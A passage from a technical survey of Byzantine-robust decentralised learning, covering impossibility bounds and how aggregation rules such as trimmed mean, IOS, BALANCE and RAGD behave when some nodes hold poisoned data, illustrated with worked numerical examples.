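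All of these impossibility arguments depend on honest nodes having conflicting losses. In *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy*, Gupta, Doan and Vaidya (2020) use a condition called 2f-redundancy, which requires the combined loss of any n − 2f or more honest nodes to have the same minimisers as the combined loss of all the honest nodes. Without it, exact recovery of the honest minimiser is impossible. The targets 0, 0, 0 and 10 violate this condition because the combined loss of the first three nodes is minimised at 0, while that of all four is minimised at 2.5.

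The condition implies that some point minimises every honest node's loss at once. For squared losses in one parameter, all honest targets would have to be equal, and each node could find the answer alone. The condition is more useful when no node can determine the answer by itself, as with sensors that each see part of an object. Suppose that the model has two parameters, p and q, whose true values are 3 and 5, and that four honest nodes make these measurements:

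| Node | Quantity measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | 3 |
| 2 | q | 5 |
| 3 | p + q | 8 |
| 4 | p − q | −2 |

With squared losses, each node alone has infinitely many minimisers, but any two nodes share only one, (3, 5). If node 5 falsely reports that 2p + q is 20, the point (3, 5) still fits four of the five results, and every other point fits at most two. So the honest nodes can recover the honest minimiser exactly without knowing which node is poisoned.

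Gupta and colleagues give an algorithm for networks in which all nodes are neighbours. Each node considers only parameters that minimise its own loss, discards the f models furthest from its own, and moves towards the rest. If the honest average is μ-strongly convex and no honest gradient changes faster than a rate L, the algorithm converges to the honest minimiser when

f/(n − f) < (√(1 + μ/L) − 1)²

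Since μ cannot exceed L under 2f-redundancy, the right-hand side is at most about 0.17. The algorithm therefore tolerates fewer than 15% poisoned nodes even in the best case, and needs at least seven nodes to tolerate one.

Exact redundancy is rare in practice. Even if all nodes draw their records from the same distribution, and so have equal population losses, their finite samples differ. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) relaxes the condition by letting the minimiser of any n − f nodes move by up to ε when up to f of them are left out. It proves that a deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error of ε only if this approximate redundancy holds, and that an error of 2ε is achievable if it does. The results also apply without a server if all nodes are neighbours and f is less than n/3. For the original targets of 0, 0, 0, 10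 and 10, ε is 2.5, so the smallest error that a deterministic algorithm can guarantee is between 2.5 and 5.

Designers can also create redundancy. In Su and Vaidya (2015), *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization-Part II*, each node holds a mixture of several input losses, and the nodes aim to minimise the average of all the inputs. If each input is stored at only one node, a single faulty node makes this impossible. With enough overlap, the nodes can correct false gradients as they would errors in a code. The simplest design for f = 1 stores each input at three nodes, so that a majority vote rejects one false copy. This recovers the clean objective, because the average includes the inputs held by faulty nodes. However, it helps only if the poisoning happens after the copying, and participants in federated learning usually do not want to copy their records to other nodes.

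### Heterogeneity sets a minimum error

Without redundancy, recovery requires a limit on how much honest nodes can differ. In the opening example, if node 5 reported −2,000 and the other nodes could not rule out that the value was genuine, the unavoidable error would rise from 3.75 to about 251.

Suppose instead that the nodes know that honest targets never differ by more than 10. A report of −20 then shows that node 5 is poisoned, because −20 is too far from the three nodes at 0. The others can exclude it and recover the honest minimiser, 2.5, exactly. Node 5 does more damage if it reports −10, because the honest targets could then be 0, 0, 0 and 10 or 0, 0, 0 and −10, with minimisers at 2.5 and −2.5. Any answer is off by at least 2.5 in one of these cases.

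The same argument gives the general bound. Let all nodes have squared losses, n − f of them with target 0 and the other f with target D.

1. If the nodes at D are poisoned, the honest minimiser is 0. If f of the nodes at 0 are poisoned instead, it is fD/(n − f).
2. Any answer is off by at least half this distance in one of the two cases, so the honest objective there exceeds its minimum by at least f²D²/(8(n − f)²).
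3. When the nodes at D are honest, the mean squared distance of the honest gradients from their mean is ζ² = f(n − 2f)D²/(n − f)².

Substituting for D gives

excess loss ≥ (1/8) · f/(n − 2f) · ζ²

For losses with curvature μ, the right-hand side is divided by μ. The bucketing paper of 2020 had already proved a lower bound of this kind, which holds however many gradients the nodes compute. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) derives a lower bound from the aggregation step. A robust aggregation rule can return the same result in every round for two problems with different minima, so a method that relies on the rule takes the same steps in both.

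For honest targets of 0, 0, 0 and 10, ζ² is 18.75 and the bound is about 0.78. The false target of −10 causes an error of 2.5, which corresponds to an excess loss of 3.125, four times the bound. This error matches a limit on aggregation rules that Boudou and colleagues use, under which no rule can guarantee a squared error below f/(n − 2f) times the variance of the honest messages. Here that limit is 18.75/3 = 6.25, or 2.5 squared.

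If all honest nodes draw from the same distribution, ζ is zero and this minimum error disappears, but poisoned nodes can still slow training. Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) prove that reaching an excess loss of ε takes at least on the order of (1 + f)/n · σ²/(με) rounds when each node uses one record per round, where σ² bounds the gradient variance within a node. Going from no poisoned nodes to one doubles this lower bound.

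A fixed ζ is itself a strong assumption. In a linear regression with squared loss, one node may hold a record with input 1 and label 0, and another a record with input 0. The first node's gradient is x, while the second's is zero everywhere. The distance between them grows with x, so no ζ is large enough for every x. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, allow for this by bounding the mean squared distance by G² + B²‖∇F_H(x)‖², so that honest nodes may differ more where the honest gradient is steeper. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee any finite error unless

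f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

Below this limit, the excess loss can still be as large as f·G²/(8μ(n − (2 + B²)f)). When B = 0, the limit is one half and the bound is the one derived above. When B² = 3, no guarantee is possible once one node in five is poisoned.

This happens in the five-node network if only nodes 4 and 5 hold data about the parameter, because the inputs at nodes 1 to 3 are all zero. Node 4 reports a target of 10 and node 5 reports −20. If one of them is poisoned, the other nodes' data cannot show which, so any answer is off by at least 15 in one of the two cases. Node 5 can make this error arbitrarily large by reporting a more distant target. A majority of honest nodes helps only if enough of them have data on that parameter.

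### Which limits remain when the attacker changes only data

The impossibility proofs barely rely on the adversary's freedom to send false messages. In both of Su and Vaidya's proofs, the faulty nodes run the algorithm correctly and only choose their own losses. Sundaram and Gharesifard's undetectable adversary pretends to hold a different loss, but an attacker who can replace that node's records could give it that loss in reality. Farhadkhani and colleagues' lower bound applies directly to data poisoning, as explained in the previous section.

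These proofs assume that the attacker can find data that produce the loss it needs. With the range check described earlier, which accepts only targets from 0 to 10, node 5 can no longer bring the minimiser to 100 or make the error grow without limit. Some error is still unavoidable. If nodes 1 to 4 report 0, 0, 0 and 10 and node 5 reports any permitted value a, the honest minimiser is a/4 if node 4 is poisoned and (10 + a)/4 if node 1 is. These are always 2.5 apart, so any estimate is off by at least 1.25 in one of the two cases, even when node 5 reports its true target.

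The same happens if the attacker can change only labels. In the spam example with ten nodes, suppose nine report that 90% of their email is spam and one reports none. If the node reporting none is poisoned, the honest log-odds are about 2.20. If it is honest and one of the others is poisoned, the honest share of spam is 80% and the log-odds are about 1.39. The reports are identical in both cases, so no method can guarantee an error below about 0.41, half the gap between the two values. However, the attacker cannot make the error arbitrarily large. There are also lower bounds specific to label poisoning.

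By contrast, the requirement that n exceed 3f no longer applies. Su and Vaidya take it from the theory of Byzantine agreement, which deals with nodes that send conflicting messages. With poisoned data, agreement is easy, and when there is only one parameter, an honest majority is enough to keep the output between the honest minimisers. For example, if one of three nodes is poisoned, the nodes could take the median of the three targets.

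The robustness conditions on the graph also matter less, because they apply to algorithms in which each node uses only its neighbours' models. A poisoned node that follows the protocol would relay other nodes' models unchanged if the protocol required it. Even in a star with a poisoned hub, the leaves could therefore receive one another's models and filter them as if they were all neighbours. Relaying takes more communication and reveals every node's model to the whole network. A Byzantine hub could alter the models it relays. Su and Vaidya note that reliable broadcast on an undirected graph with Byzantine nodes requires the graph to stay connected after any 2f nodes are removed, whereas removing the hub alone disconnects a star.

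Relaying does not remove the limit that f-local sets impose. In the network of 40 nodes, every core node could receive all ten outer nodes' models and still be unable to determine whether their targets of 10 were genuine. Only a tighter bound on the number of poisoned nodes would help. Given a bound of one poisoned node in the whole network, the core nodes could infer that at least nine of the ten outer nodes were honest.

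## Robust aggregation rules and the objective they leave

Most defences change only the last step of the training round, replacing the weighted average with a robust aggregation rule. Such a rule can change how much each local loss counts, including honest losses, but it cannot repair a poisoned one.

The five-node network shows how much the rules differ. All five nodes are neighbours unless stated otherwise. The honest targets are 0, 0, 0 and 10, so the honest minimiser is 2.5. Node 5 is poisoned but follows the protocol.

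### Trimmed mean and median

A node computes a trimmed mean from its own model, its neighbours' models and an upper limit f on the number of bad ones. For each parameter, it drops the f highest and f lowest values and averages the rest. The median keeps only the middle value, or the mean of the middle two.

Let node 5 have the target −20 and let f = 1. If all five models equal x at the start of a round, node j's gradient step changes its model to x − γ(x − a_j), so the models are in the same order as the targets. Every node drops the lowest model, which is node 5's, and the highest, which is node 4's. The other three average to x − γx. All five models therefore stay equal and follow gradient descent on ½x², the loss of nodes 1 to 3. They converge to 0. Su and Vaidya's algorithm reaches the same point by discarding extreme gradients.

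Trimming also removes node 4 here, but it still reduces the error from 4.5 under plain averaging to 2.5. Node 5 does not need an extreme target to have this effect, since any target of 0 or below gives the same result. A target of 10 or above gives a result of 10/3.

The median is 0 whatever target node 5 holds, so it is 0 even with the node's original target of 10, when the clean minimiser is 4. With squared losses in one parameter, a network that uses the median minimises the sum of the distances |x − a_i| instead of the sum of their squares.

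In a model with many parameters, node 4's values may be extreme for some parameters and ordinary for others. Each parameter then has its own effective weights, so in general no single weighted sum of local losses describes what the network minimises.

On sparse graphs, the median and the trimmed mean can stop nodes from agreeing even when every node is honest. Suppose two triangles of nodes are joined by one edge, and the target is 0 for every node in the first triangle and 10 for every node in the second. A node at either end of the joining edge has three models from its own triangle, including its own, and one from the other. The median excludes the other triangle's model, and so does a trimmed mean with f = 1. The two triangles therefore train separately and end at 0 and 10, although the honest minimiser is 5.

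Wu, Chen and Ling (2022), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules*, found this kind of disagreement in experiments. They used ten honest and two Byzantine nodes, with a 70% chance of a link between any two, and gave the honest nodes different kinds of data. The Byzantine nodes sent models with reversed signs. The median, Krum and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the models) performed poorly, although all three had worked well with a server.

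### Clipping and disagreement penalties

ClippedGossip, the rule of He and colleagues, keeps every neighbour but limits how far each one can pull. Node i measures the difference between each model it receives and its own. If a difference is longer than a threshold τ, the node shortens it to length τ. It then adds the weighted sum of the differences to its own model:

x_i(new) = y_i + Σ_j w_ij · clip(y_j − y_i, τ)

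Suppose the step size is 0.1 and all weights are 1/5. As long as every honest node clips node 5's model, the mean of the honest models settles at 2.5 − 2τ, so a false target of −2,000 does no more harm than one of −20. Lowering the threshold τ reduces node 5's effect on this mean but can leave the honest models further apart, because the nodes also clip the differences between honest models. With τ = 0.5, the mean is 1.5, but nodes 1 to 3 are at 0 and node 4 is at 6. With τ = 1.25, the honest nodes nearly agree, but their mean is 0.

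The effect of a fixed threshold also depends on the step size. With a step size of 0.01, no two models differ by more than about 0.3, so a threshold of 0.5 clips nothing and the network converges to −2. Nodes therefore have to adapt the threshold to the models they receive.

He and colleagues prove their guarantee for

τ_i² = (1/b_i) · Σ w_ij·‖y_i − y_j‖²

where the sum covers honest neighbours only and b_i is the total weight of node i's Byzantine neighbours. No node can compute this without knowing who is honest, which, as *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) notes, contradicts a basic assumption of the problem. He and colleagues used a different threshold in their experiments, and their theory does not cover it. Even the ideal threshold would leave nodes 1 to 3 at 0 in our example. At each of these nodes it equals the distance to node 4's model, so the clipped pull from node 5 exactly cancels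 node 4's honest pull.

A disagreement penalty works in a similar way, but it is part of the objective from the start. The nodes minimise

f_1(x_1) + … + f_n(x_n) + η · Σ ‖x_i − x_j‖

where the last sum covers all pairs of neighbours. In each round, a node follows its own gradient and also moves a fixed distance, γη, towards each neighbour, however far away that neighbour is. (Some versions apply this to each parameter separately.) The squared penalty implicit in fixed-step averaging behaves differently, because a neighbour twice as far away pulls twice as hard.

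With node 5 at −20, the honest nodes reach exact agreement only when η is at least 2.5. They then settle at 2.5 − η, which falls from 0 at η = 2.5 to the poisoned minimiser of −2 at η = 4.5, and they stay at −2 under stronger penalties. With η = 1, they disagree just as they do under clipping with τ = 0.5. Wu and colleagues criticise these methods because the right penalty depends on the task and is hard to find. Peng and colleagues say that one version, which uses a total variation penalty, achieves an error of the best possible order when Byzantine nodes send false models and honest data differ widely.

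### Removing outliers one at a time

Wu and colleagues' own rule is called iterative outlier scissor, or IOS. It starts from a doubly stochastic mixing matrix, such as one built by the Metropolis rule, and an estimate of how many of a node's neighbours are Byzantine. The node then does the following:

1. It computes the weighted average of all the models it still trusts, including its own.
2. It discards the model furthest from that average, but never its own.
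3. It repeats these steps until it has discarded the estimated number, then averages the remaining models.

In the five-node network with one removal, IOS recovers the exact honest minimiser when node 5 is at −20. The average of the targets is −2, and node 5 is 18 away from it, while node 4 is only 12 away. Nodes 1 to 4 therefore all discard node 5's model and converge to 2.5.

A less extreme lie is more effective. If node 5 has a target of −9, the average is 0.2 and node 4 is now the furthest away, at 9.8 against 9.2. Nodes 1 to 3 discard node 4's model, keep the poisoned one and settle at −2.25. Plain averaging would have ended at 0.2. The table shows where nodes 1 to 3 settle under each rule:

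| Rule | Node 5 at −20 | Node 5 at −9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | −2 | 0.2 |
| Trimmed mean, f = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Median | 0 | 0 |
| Clipping, τ = 1.25, step size 0.1 | −0.06 | 0.2 |
| Disagreement penalty, η = 2.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| IOS, one removal | 2.5 | −2.25 |

IOS succeeds at −20 only because node 5 is the poisoned node. If node 4 were poisoned instead, nodes 1 to 3 would still settle at 2.5, although the honest minimiser would be −5.

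IOS needs a good estimate of the number of Byzantine neighbours. Because Byzantine nodes can also misreport how many neighbours they have, Wu and colleagues suggest checking the graph with a separate protocol before building the mixing matrix.

### Accepting only models close to one's own

BALANCE does not require an estimate of the number of attackers. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*. In round t of T, node i accepts a neighbour's model y_j if

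‖y_i − y_j‖ ≤ c · exp(−k·t/T) · ‖y_i‖

and ignores it otherwise. It then averages the accepted models and mixes the result with its own, giving its own a share α. The default settings are c = 0.3, k = 1 and α = 0.5, so the permitted distance falls from 30% of the length of the node's own model to about 11%.

The limit depends on where zero lies, because it is relative to the model's length. Suppose the five nodes all start at 0, take steps of 0.1, and keep their own model when they accept no other. Nodes 1 to 3 stay at 0, where the permitted distance is zero. Node 4 moves to 1 on its first step, which is too far from the other models for it to accept any of them, so it trains alone until it reaches 10. Now add 100 to every target and starting point, which leaves the problem otherwise unchanged. The permitted distance is then always more than 10, while the models differ by at most a few units.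 Every node accepts node 5's model, and the mean of all five models converges to 98, which corresponds to −2 in the original problem.

Fang and colleagues (2024) prove that, for a strongly convex loss, each honest node's excess loss falls at the usual rate until it reaches at most

2Lγσ²/μ + 2c(1 − α)GB/(μγ)

where L limits the curvature of the loss, σ² is the variance of the gradients that nodes compute on samples of their data, G bounds the length of the gradient and B the length of the model. The first term is present without any attack. The second reflects what an accepted model can do. With the default settings, the accepted models can move a node by up to 15% of its model's length in one early round, and smaller gradient steps take longer to undo this. The number of attackers does not appear in the bound. The theorem requires the honest nodes to remain connected to one another once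 the attackers are gone, and it assumes that all honest data come from the same distribution, which excludes our example.

The experiments did use different data at different nodes, apart from one test on synthetic data. In most of them, four of 20 nodes were malicious and each node had ten neighbours. Two of the attacks changed data, by flipping labels or corrupting features, and the others manipulated messages. Fang and colleagues also count their backdoor attack among the latter. They measured the highest test error among the honest nodes, so that a good average could not hide one bad model. These are some of the results on MNIST:

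| Rule | No attack | Flipped labels | Corrupted features | Models designed to defeat trimming | Models designed to defeat BALANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 10% | 10% | 90% | 91% | 90% |
| Trimmed mean | 11% | 12% | 49% | 81% | 87% |
| Median | 14% | 14% | 45% | 63% | 66% |
| ClippedGossip | 10% | 10% | 10% | 91% | 91% |
| BALANCE | 10% | 10% | 11% | 11% | 11% |

Nodes that trained alone had an error rate of 29%, so in many of these cases an honest node would have done better without the network. BALANCE stayed close to 10% throughout and withstood the attack designed against it even when 80% of the nodes were malicious. However, nodes accept malicious models if c is set too large, and a k that is too large soon makes them reject honest ones.

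The table is much less informative about flipped labels, which hardly affected any of the rules on MNIST. On the other three real data sets, BALANCE's highest error under this attack was 17% for clothing images, 5% for smartphone activity records and 12% for photographs of faces, compared with 21%, 4% and 16% for plain averaging. Plain averaging did better than both the trimmed mean and the median on all four real data sets, which later theory helps to explain.

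A node can also test the models it receives on its own data. In UBAR, another rule in these experiments, a node first selects the models closest to its own, then keeps only those with a lower loss on its data than its own model. This can favour poisoned models when honest nodes have different data. Suppose all five models are at 2.5 and node 5's target is −9. After the next gradient step, node 1 drops node 4's model as the most distant. Of the remaining three, only node 5's passes the loss test, so node 1 learns from the poisoned node alone. In the experiments, UBAR's highest error on MNIST was 14% with flipped labels but 90% with corrupted features.

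### Robust rules as averaging over honest neighbours

Peng and colleagues describe many of these rules in a common framework, which builds on one by Wu and colleagues. It compares a rule's output with a weighted average over honest nodes only. Let M be a mixing matrix for the honest nodes. It is called virtual because no node computes it or knows who is honest. For honest node i, write ȳ_i for the average of its own and its honest neighbours' models with the weights in row i. The rule is (ρ, M)-robust if, whatever the poisoned neighbours send,

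‖output at node i − ȳ_i‖ ≤ ρ · max ‖y_j − ȳ_i‖

where the maximum covers node i and its honest neighbours. A small ρ means that the rule nearly ignores the poisoned models. If the honest models are identical, the output must equal them.

In the five-node network with node 5 at −20, let M give each honest node a weight of 1/4. In terms of the targets, the virtual average is 2.5, the trimmed mean is 0, and the honest node furthest from the average is 7.5 away. So ρ for the trimmed mean must be at least 2.5/7.5 = 1/3.

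Peng and colleagues give the following orders of magnitude in terms of δ_max, the local contamination rate (which here counts the node itself as part of its neighbourhood):

| Rule | Order of ρ | Columns of M |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | δ_max/(1 − 2δ_max) | need not sum to one |
| FABA | δ_max/(1 − 3δ_max) | need not sum to one |
| Centred clipping | √δ_max | need not sum to one |
| ClippedGossip | √(δ_max(1 − δ_max)) | sum to one |
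| IOS | δ_max/(1 − 3δ_max) | sum to one |

FABA removes outliers as IOS does but uses unweighted averages. Centred clipping shortens differences from a reference point. With one node in five poisoned, the expression for the trimmed mean equals 0.2/0.6, or 1/3, as in the example.

Peng and colleagues' first theorem shows how ρ and M affect the trained model. Let q contain the effective weights of M, calculated as for any mixing matrix, and let R be the number of honest nodes. The theorem uses two further quantities:

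- β is the sum of |q_i − 1/R| over the honest nodes. It measures how unequal their effective weights are, and it is zero if M is doubly stochastic.
- λ is the largest row sum of absolute values in M after subtracting q from every row. It is zero if one round of averaging brings all honest nodes to the same model, and larger on sparse graphs.

Suppose that the losses have limited curvature, the honest objective has a lower bound, honest gradients differ from their mean by at most ξ, λ is below 1 and ρ is below (1 − λ)/4. With a suitable step size, the honest nodes' models come together as training continues, and the average squared length of the honest gradient falls to the order of

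[ρ²/(1 − λ − 4ρ)² + β²] · ξ²

The first term comes from imperfect filtering. For the trimmed mean in our example, ρξ = 7.5/3 = 2.5, which equals the length of the honest gradient at 0. The theorem does not apply there, because λ = 0 and ρ would have to be below 1/4. The second term comes from unequal weights among honest nodes and remains even with perfect filtering. The gradient of the unweighted honest objective has length at most βξ at the minimiser of the q-weighted one. For the star with five honest nodes, equal weights in each row and node 5 as the hub, β is 24/65 and ξ is 6, so the bound is about 2.2. The actual gradient has length 1.4, the distance between the minimisers 5.4 and 4 found earlier.

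This explains why Wu and colleagues designed IOS around a doubly stochastic matrix. When δ_max and λ are small, squaring the table's values gives an error of order δ_max²ξ² for IOS and δ_maxξ² for ClippedGossip. Trimming can leave an error even when nobody is poisoned, because β does not depend on the attacker. *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning* (2023) reports that the same two properties, a small ρ and nearly equal weights, also matter when honest nodes add noise to their models for privacy.

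The bound does not depend on A, which measures how far the poisoned gradients lie from the honest ones. A robust rule therefore protects against arbitrarily bad data, but its guarantee weakens as the honest nodes differ more from one another. The condition on λ is also strict. In a star of five honest nodes with Metropolis weights, λ is 1.2, so the theorem gives no guarantee even though ordinary averaging would converge. If removing the poisoned nodes disconnects the honest ones, no choice of M can satisfy the condition.

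### How many attackers robust gossip can tolerate

*Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* examines when an aggregation rule stops being useful. Suppose each honest node holds a vector and must estimate the mean of all the honest vectors. At a minimum, communication under the rule must reduce the honest nodes' average squared distance to that mean. Otherwise, they would do better to keep their own vectors.

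Whether an algorithm is guaranteed to tolerate Byzantine nodes depends on two numbers. The first, b, is the largest total weight of Byzantine neighbours at any honest node, which is the number of those neighbours if every link has weight 1. The second, μ_2, is the algebraic connectivity of the honest part of the graph. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of that part's Laplacian matrix, and is low when few links join one large group of nodes to another. If an algorithm's guarantee assumes nothing about the graph except b and μ_2, it must require 2b < μ_2. Otherwise the algorithm fails on some graph with those values, however many honest neighbours each node has.

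For example, the honest nodes might form two large groups, where each node is linked to every other node in its own group and to k nodes in the other. The algebraic connectivity is then 2k, so the condition becomes b < k. Each node needs more honest links to the other group than it has Byzantine neighbours, and extra links within its own group do not help.

When all nodes are neighbours, the condition is the familiar limit of one third. The condition does not determine whether a specific graph can tolerate a specific failure, since some graphs may tolerate more than the worst one with the same connectivity. Like the requirement that n exceed 3f, the limit may also not apply to poisoned nodes that follow the protocol, which Mao and colleagues designed their filter, RAGD, to handle.

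The paper's own rule clips differences, like ClippedGossip, but sets the threshold at the length of the 2b-th longest difference, which a node can compute. It is proven to work if 4b < μ_2, which means fewer than one Byzantine node in five when every node is connected to every other. The five-node network with one attacker is exactly on that boundary, so the proof does not cover it. A rule that discards the b longest differences is proven to work only for 8b < μ_2. Clipping could reach the optimal limit if nodes knew which others were honest, but it is not known whether any practical rule can.

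Earlier guarantees were much weaker. The one that Wu and colleagues prove for IOS requires roughly 8b√R ≤ μ_2, so in a fully connected network with 100 honest nodes, it covers only about 1% Byzantine nodes. The theory therefore does not cover the settings in which people test IOS, although IOS may still work beyond that limit.

Under attack, each round of averaging brings the honest models closer together but also gives the attackers another chance to shift the honest models' mean. These shifts add up over repeated rounds, so the honest models may agree closely and still be further from their original mean, on average, than when they started.

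The same paper introduces an attack that exploits this weakness by finding the two halves of the honest graph with the fewest links between them and pushing their models apart. In a test on MNIST with an algebraic connectivity of 16, it disrupted ClippedGossip, IOS and the rule that discards differences more than older attacks did, but the new clipping rule held up well. All the attacks in this comparison manipulated messages.

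### Choosing new neighbours at random

On a fixed graph, most of a node's neighbours may be poisoned throughout training. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) avoids this by having each node request models from s random nodes in each round and combine them with its own using a robust rule. Because each node chooses which nodes to request models from, attackers cannot flood the network with messages.

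The number of attackers in a sample is random, so the method needs a bound b̂ that the number of attackers in any honest node's sample is unlikely to exceed in any round. With a sample size of s, b̂/(s + 1) must stay below one half. For a fixed share of attackers, s only has to grow with the logarithm of the network's size. In a simulation with 100,000 nodes, 10% of them corrupted, samples of 30 were enough to give every honest node an honest majority through 200 rounds.

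With high probability, the squared honest gradient falls to the order of (b̂ + 1)/(s + 1) times the heterogeneity bound, in the mean-squared measure. The attackers' position no longer matters, and every honest node has the same chance of being in a sample, so no honest loss gains weight from its place in the graph. But the worst sample can have a much higher share of attackers than the whole network. In one experiment with 100 nodes, ten attackers and s = 15, b̂ was 7, so the method had to tolerate 44% attackers in a sample, although they made up only 10% of the network. With more than ten attackers, that share would have exceeded 50%.

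El Mrini and colleagues report high accuracy on MNIST in that experiment and in another with six attackers among 30 nodes. On CIFAR-10, with three attackers among 20 nodes, sampling six models per round gave close to 75% accuracy, about as good as contacting every node. The attackers sent false models, and could send a different one to each node, so these results do not measure the effect of poisoned data. The method also requires that any node can contact any other, which many decentralised systems do not allow.

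### Identifying attackers to reach the exact minimum

Every method so far has a remaining error that more training does not remove. In *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) propose to identify the attackers, cut their links and then train normally. Training has three phases:

1. The nodes run an existing robust method, such as IOS or BALANCE, until their models are close together.
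2. Each node computes two gradients on separate halves of a reserved part of its data and sends both to its neighbours, which use them to score it.
3. Each node stops listening to the neighbours it has identified as attackers. The remaining nodes train with ordinary averaging and divide their gradients by their estimated effective weights, so that each honest loss counts equally.

To score neighbour j, node i computes a robust average ĝ of its neighbours' first gradients and multiplies the two deviations from it:

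S_ij = (first gradient of j − ĝ) · (second gradient of j − ĝ)

The full version also rescales the deviations. If j is honest, both deviations are sampling noise from separate records, so the score is as likely to be negative as positive. If j's data come from a different distribution, both deviations point the same way and the score is large and positive. Each node uses the negative scores to estimate how many honest neighbours have equally large positive scores by chance. It then chooses a cut-off so that, by this estimate, no more than a chosen share of the neighbours it rejects are honest.

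If the nodes reject every attacker and the remaining honest links still connect them, the honest gradient goes to zero at the same rate as in a network without attackers. This guarantee assumes that fewer than half the nodes are Byzantine and that their gradients differ enough from honest ones to be distinguishable from noise. In linear regression simulations, detection became less reliable when the false parameters were close to the true ones.

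Zhang and colleagues also trained image classifiers on 150 nodes, 30 of them Byzantine, with a 50% chance of a link between any two. One attack replaced the attackers' images with mixtures of images and noise, and the other two falsified gradients. These are the accuracies on MNIST for the average of the honest models, or for the largest connected group after identification:

| Attack | Plain averaging | IOS | BALANCE | IOS, then identification | BALANCE, then identification |
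|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted images | 65.0% | 95.2% | 86.5% | 97.4% | 97.1% |
| Noisy false gradients | 37.3% | 76.3% | 97.3% | 96.9% | 97.3% |
| Reversed honest gradient | 10.4% | 10.9% | 97.2% | 97.4% | 97.3% |

IOS did better than BALANCE against corrupted images but much worse against false gradients, so a ranking based on manipulated messages may not hold for poisoned data. The order under corrupted images reversed on Fashion-MNIST, where BALANCE reached 83.5% and IOS 79.5%. Zhang and colleagues attribute IOS's failures to its need for an accurate count of Byzantine neighbours.

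In the MNIST tests, the nodes identified every attacker but also rejected some honest neighbours. The target was for honest nodes to make up 20% of the rejected neighbours, but in one case they made up 39.9%. Each node had about 15 Byzantine and 60 honest neighbours, so in that case it cut off roughly ten honest ones. This did little harm because all honest nodes drew their data from the same distribution and the remaining links kept them connected.

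The method depends on that assumption about the data. In the five-node network, node 4's two gradients would both deviate in the same direction from those of nodes 1 to 3, because its target differs from theirs. If nodes 1 to 3 used the median as their robust average, node 4's score would be 100 and node 5's would be 400. Neither score is negative, so there would be no sign of a false alarm. Nodes 1 to 3 would reject both nodes and converge exactly to 0, the same point that trimming reaches.

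## A filter designed for poisoned but obedient nodes

Mao (2022), in *Towards Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, imagines fifty hospitals that train a model to detect lung cancer on X-rays. One of them uploads X-rays of broken bones by mistake. Its software still averages models and passes on messages as the other hospitals' software does, so the wrong images affect training only through the gradient of that hospital's local loss.

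Resilient averaging gradient descent (RAGD) screens only gradients, unlike most of the rules in the previous section, which screen models. *Decentralized Learning Robust to Data Poisoning Attacks* (Mao, Data and colleagues, 2022) introduced the algorithm, and a later journal article by the same group adds fuller proofs and an experiment.

### What RAGD assumes

RAGD treats data poisoning in a network without a server as a problem of its own, under three main assumptions:

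- The graph is fixed and connected, and its mixing matrix is doubly stochastic. Each node knows the weights it gives its neighbours.
- At every node, the poisoned nodes among those it listens to have a total weight of at most ε, which is below 1/2. All nodes know ε.
- The gradients of any two original local losses differ by at most κ.

The second assumption limits the combined weight of poisoned neighbours, so one with a small weight counts little towards the limit. The limit applies at poisoned nodes as well as honest ones, and each node counts as its own neighbour, so a poisoned node must give its own gradient less than half the total weight.

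The attacker may replace a local loss with any function that has a gradient, so the analysis is not limited to label poisoning.

### Averaging models, then filtering gradients

All nodes start with the same model, x = 0. Each iteration then has an inner loop of plain averaging, followed by one filtered gradient step:

1. The nodes average their models with their neighbours τ times, without any filter.
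2. Each node computes the gradient of its local loss at the resulting model and sends it to its neighbours.
3. Each node filters the gradients it has received, together with its own, and takes a step along the weighted average of those that remain.

In the ordinary training round, a poisoned node adds its false gradient to its model before sending the model out. Under RAGD, a poisoned node also runs the filter, so it may discard its own gradient and follow those of its neighbours. The nodes can therefore average their models without a filter, because every model has moved only along filtered gradients. RAGD requires more communication, since each gradient step takes τ exchanges of models and one of gradients.

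The filter in step 3 works as follows:

1. Find the two gradients that are furthest apart.
2. For each of the two, add up its distances to all the remaining gradients, multiplying each distance by the other gradient's weight. Drop the one with the larger sum.
3. Repeat until the dropped gradients have a total weight of at least ε.
4. If the last gradient dropped has a weight above ε, restore it, because by assumption no poisoned node has that much weight.

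### The filter in the five-node network

Let all five nodes be neighbours with weights of 1/5, and let ε = 0.2, so that each node drops one gradient. The original targets were 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, so κ = 10.

If node 5 has the false target −20, the gradients at x are x, x, x, x − 10 and x + 20. The gradients of nodes 4 and 5 are furthest apart. Node 5's weighted sum of distances is 18, which is larger than node 4's sum of 12, so every node drops node 5's gradient. The other four gradients average to x − 2.5, and the network converges to the honest minimiser, 2.5.

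A false target of 0 does more harm. Node 4 is now the outlier, with a sum of 8 compared with 2 for every other node, so the filter drops its honest gradient and the network converges to 0. Plain averaging would have converged to 2, half as far from the clean minimiser of 4. The filter removes a weight of at least ε even when all the gradients lie within κ of one another, because its stopping rule does not include κ.

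A variant of the filter could stop as soon as all the remaining gradients were within κ. The table compares where the network settles for different targets at node 5:

| Rule | −20 | −9 | 0 | 10 (no attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | −2 | 0.2 | 2 | 4 |
| RAGD, ε = 0.2 | 2.5 | −2.25 | 0 | 2.5 |
| RAGD, ε = 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Variant that stops within κ = 10 | 2.5 | −2.25 | 2 | 4 |

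The variant would not filter unpoisoned data, but the nodes would need to know κ. It would not help against a target of −9, where both filters drop node 4 first and then minimise the average loss of nodes 1 to 3 and the poisoned node. IOS failed in the same way.

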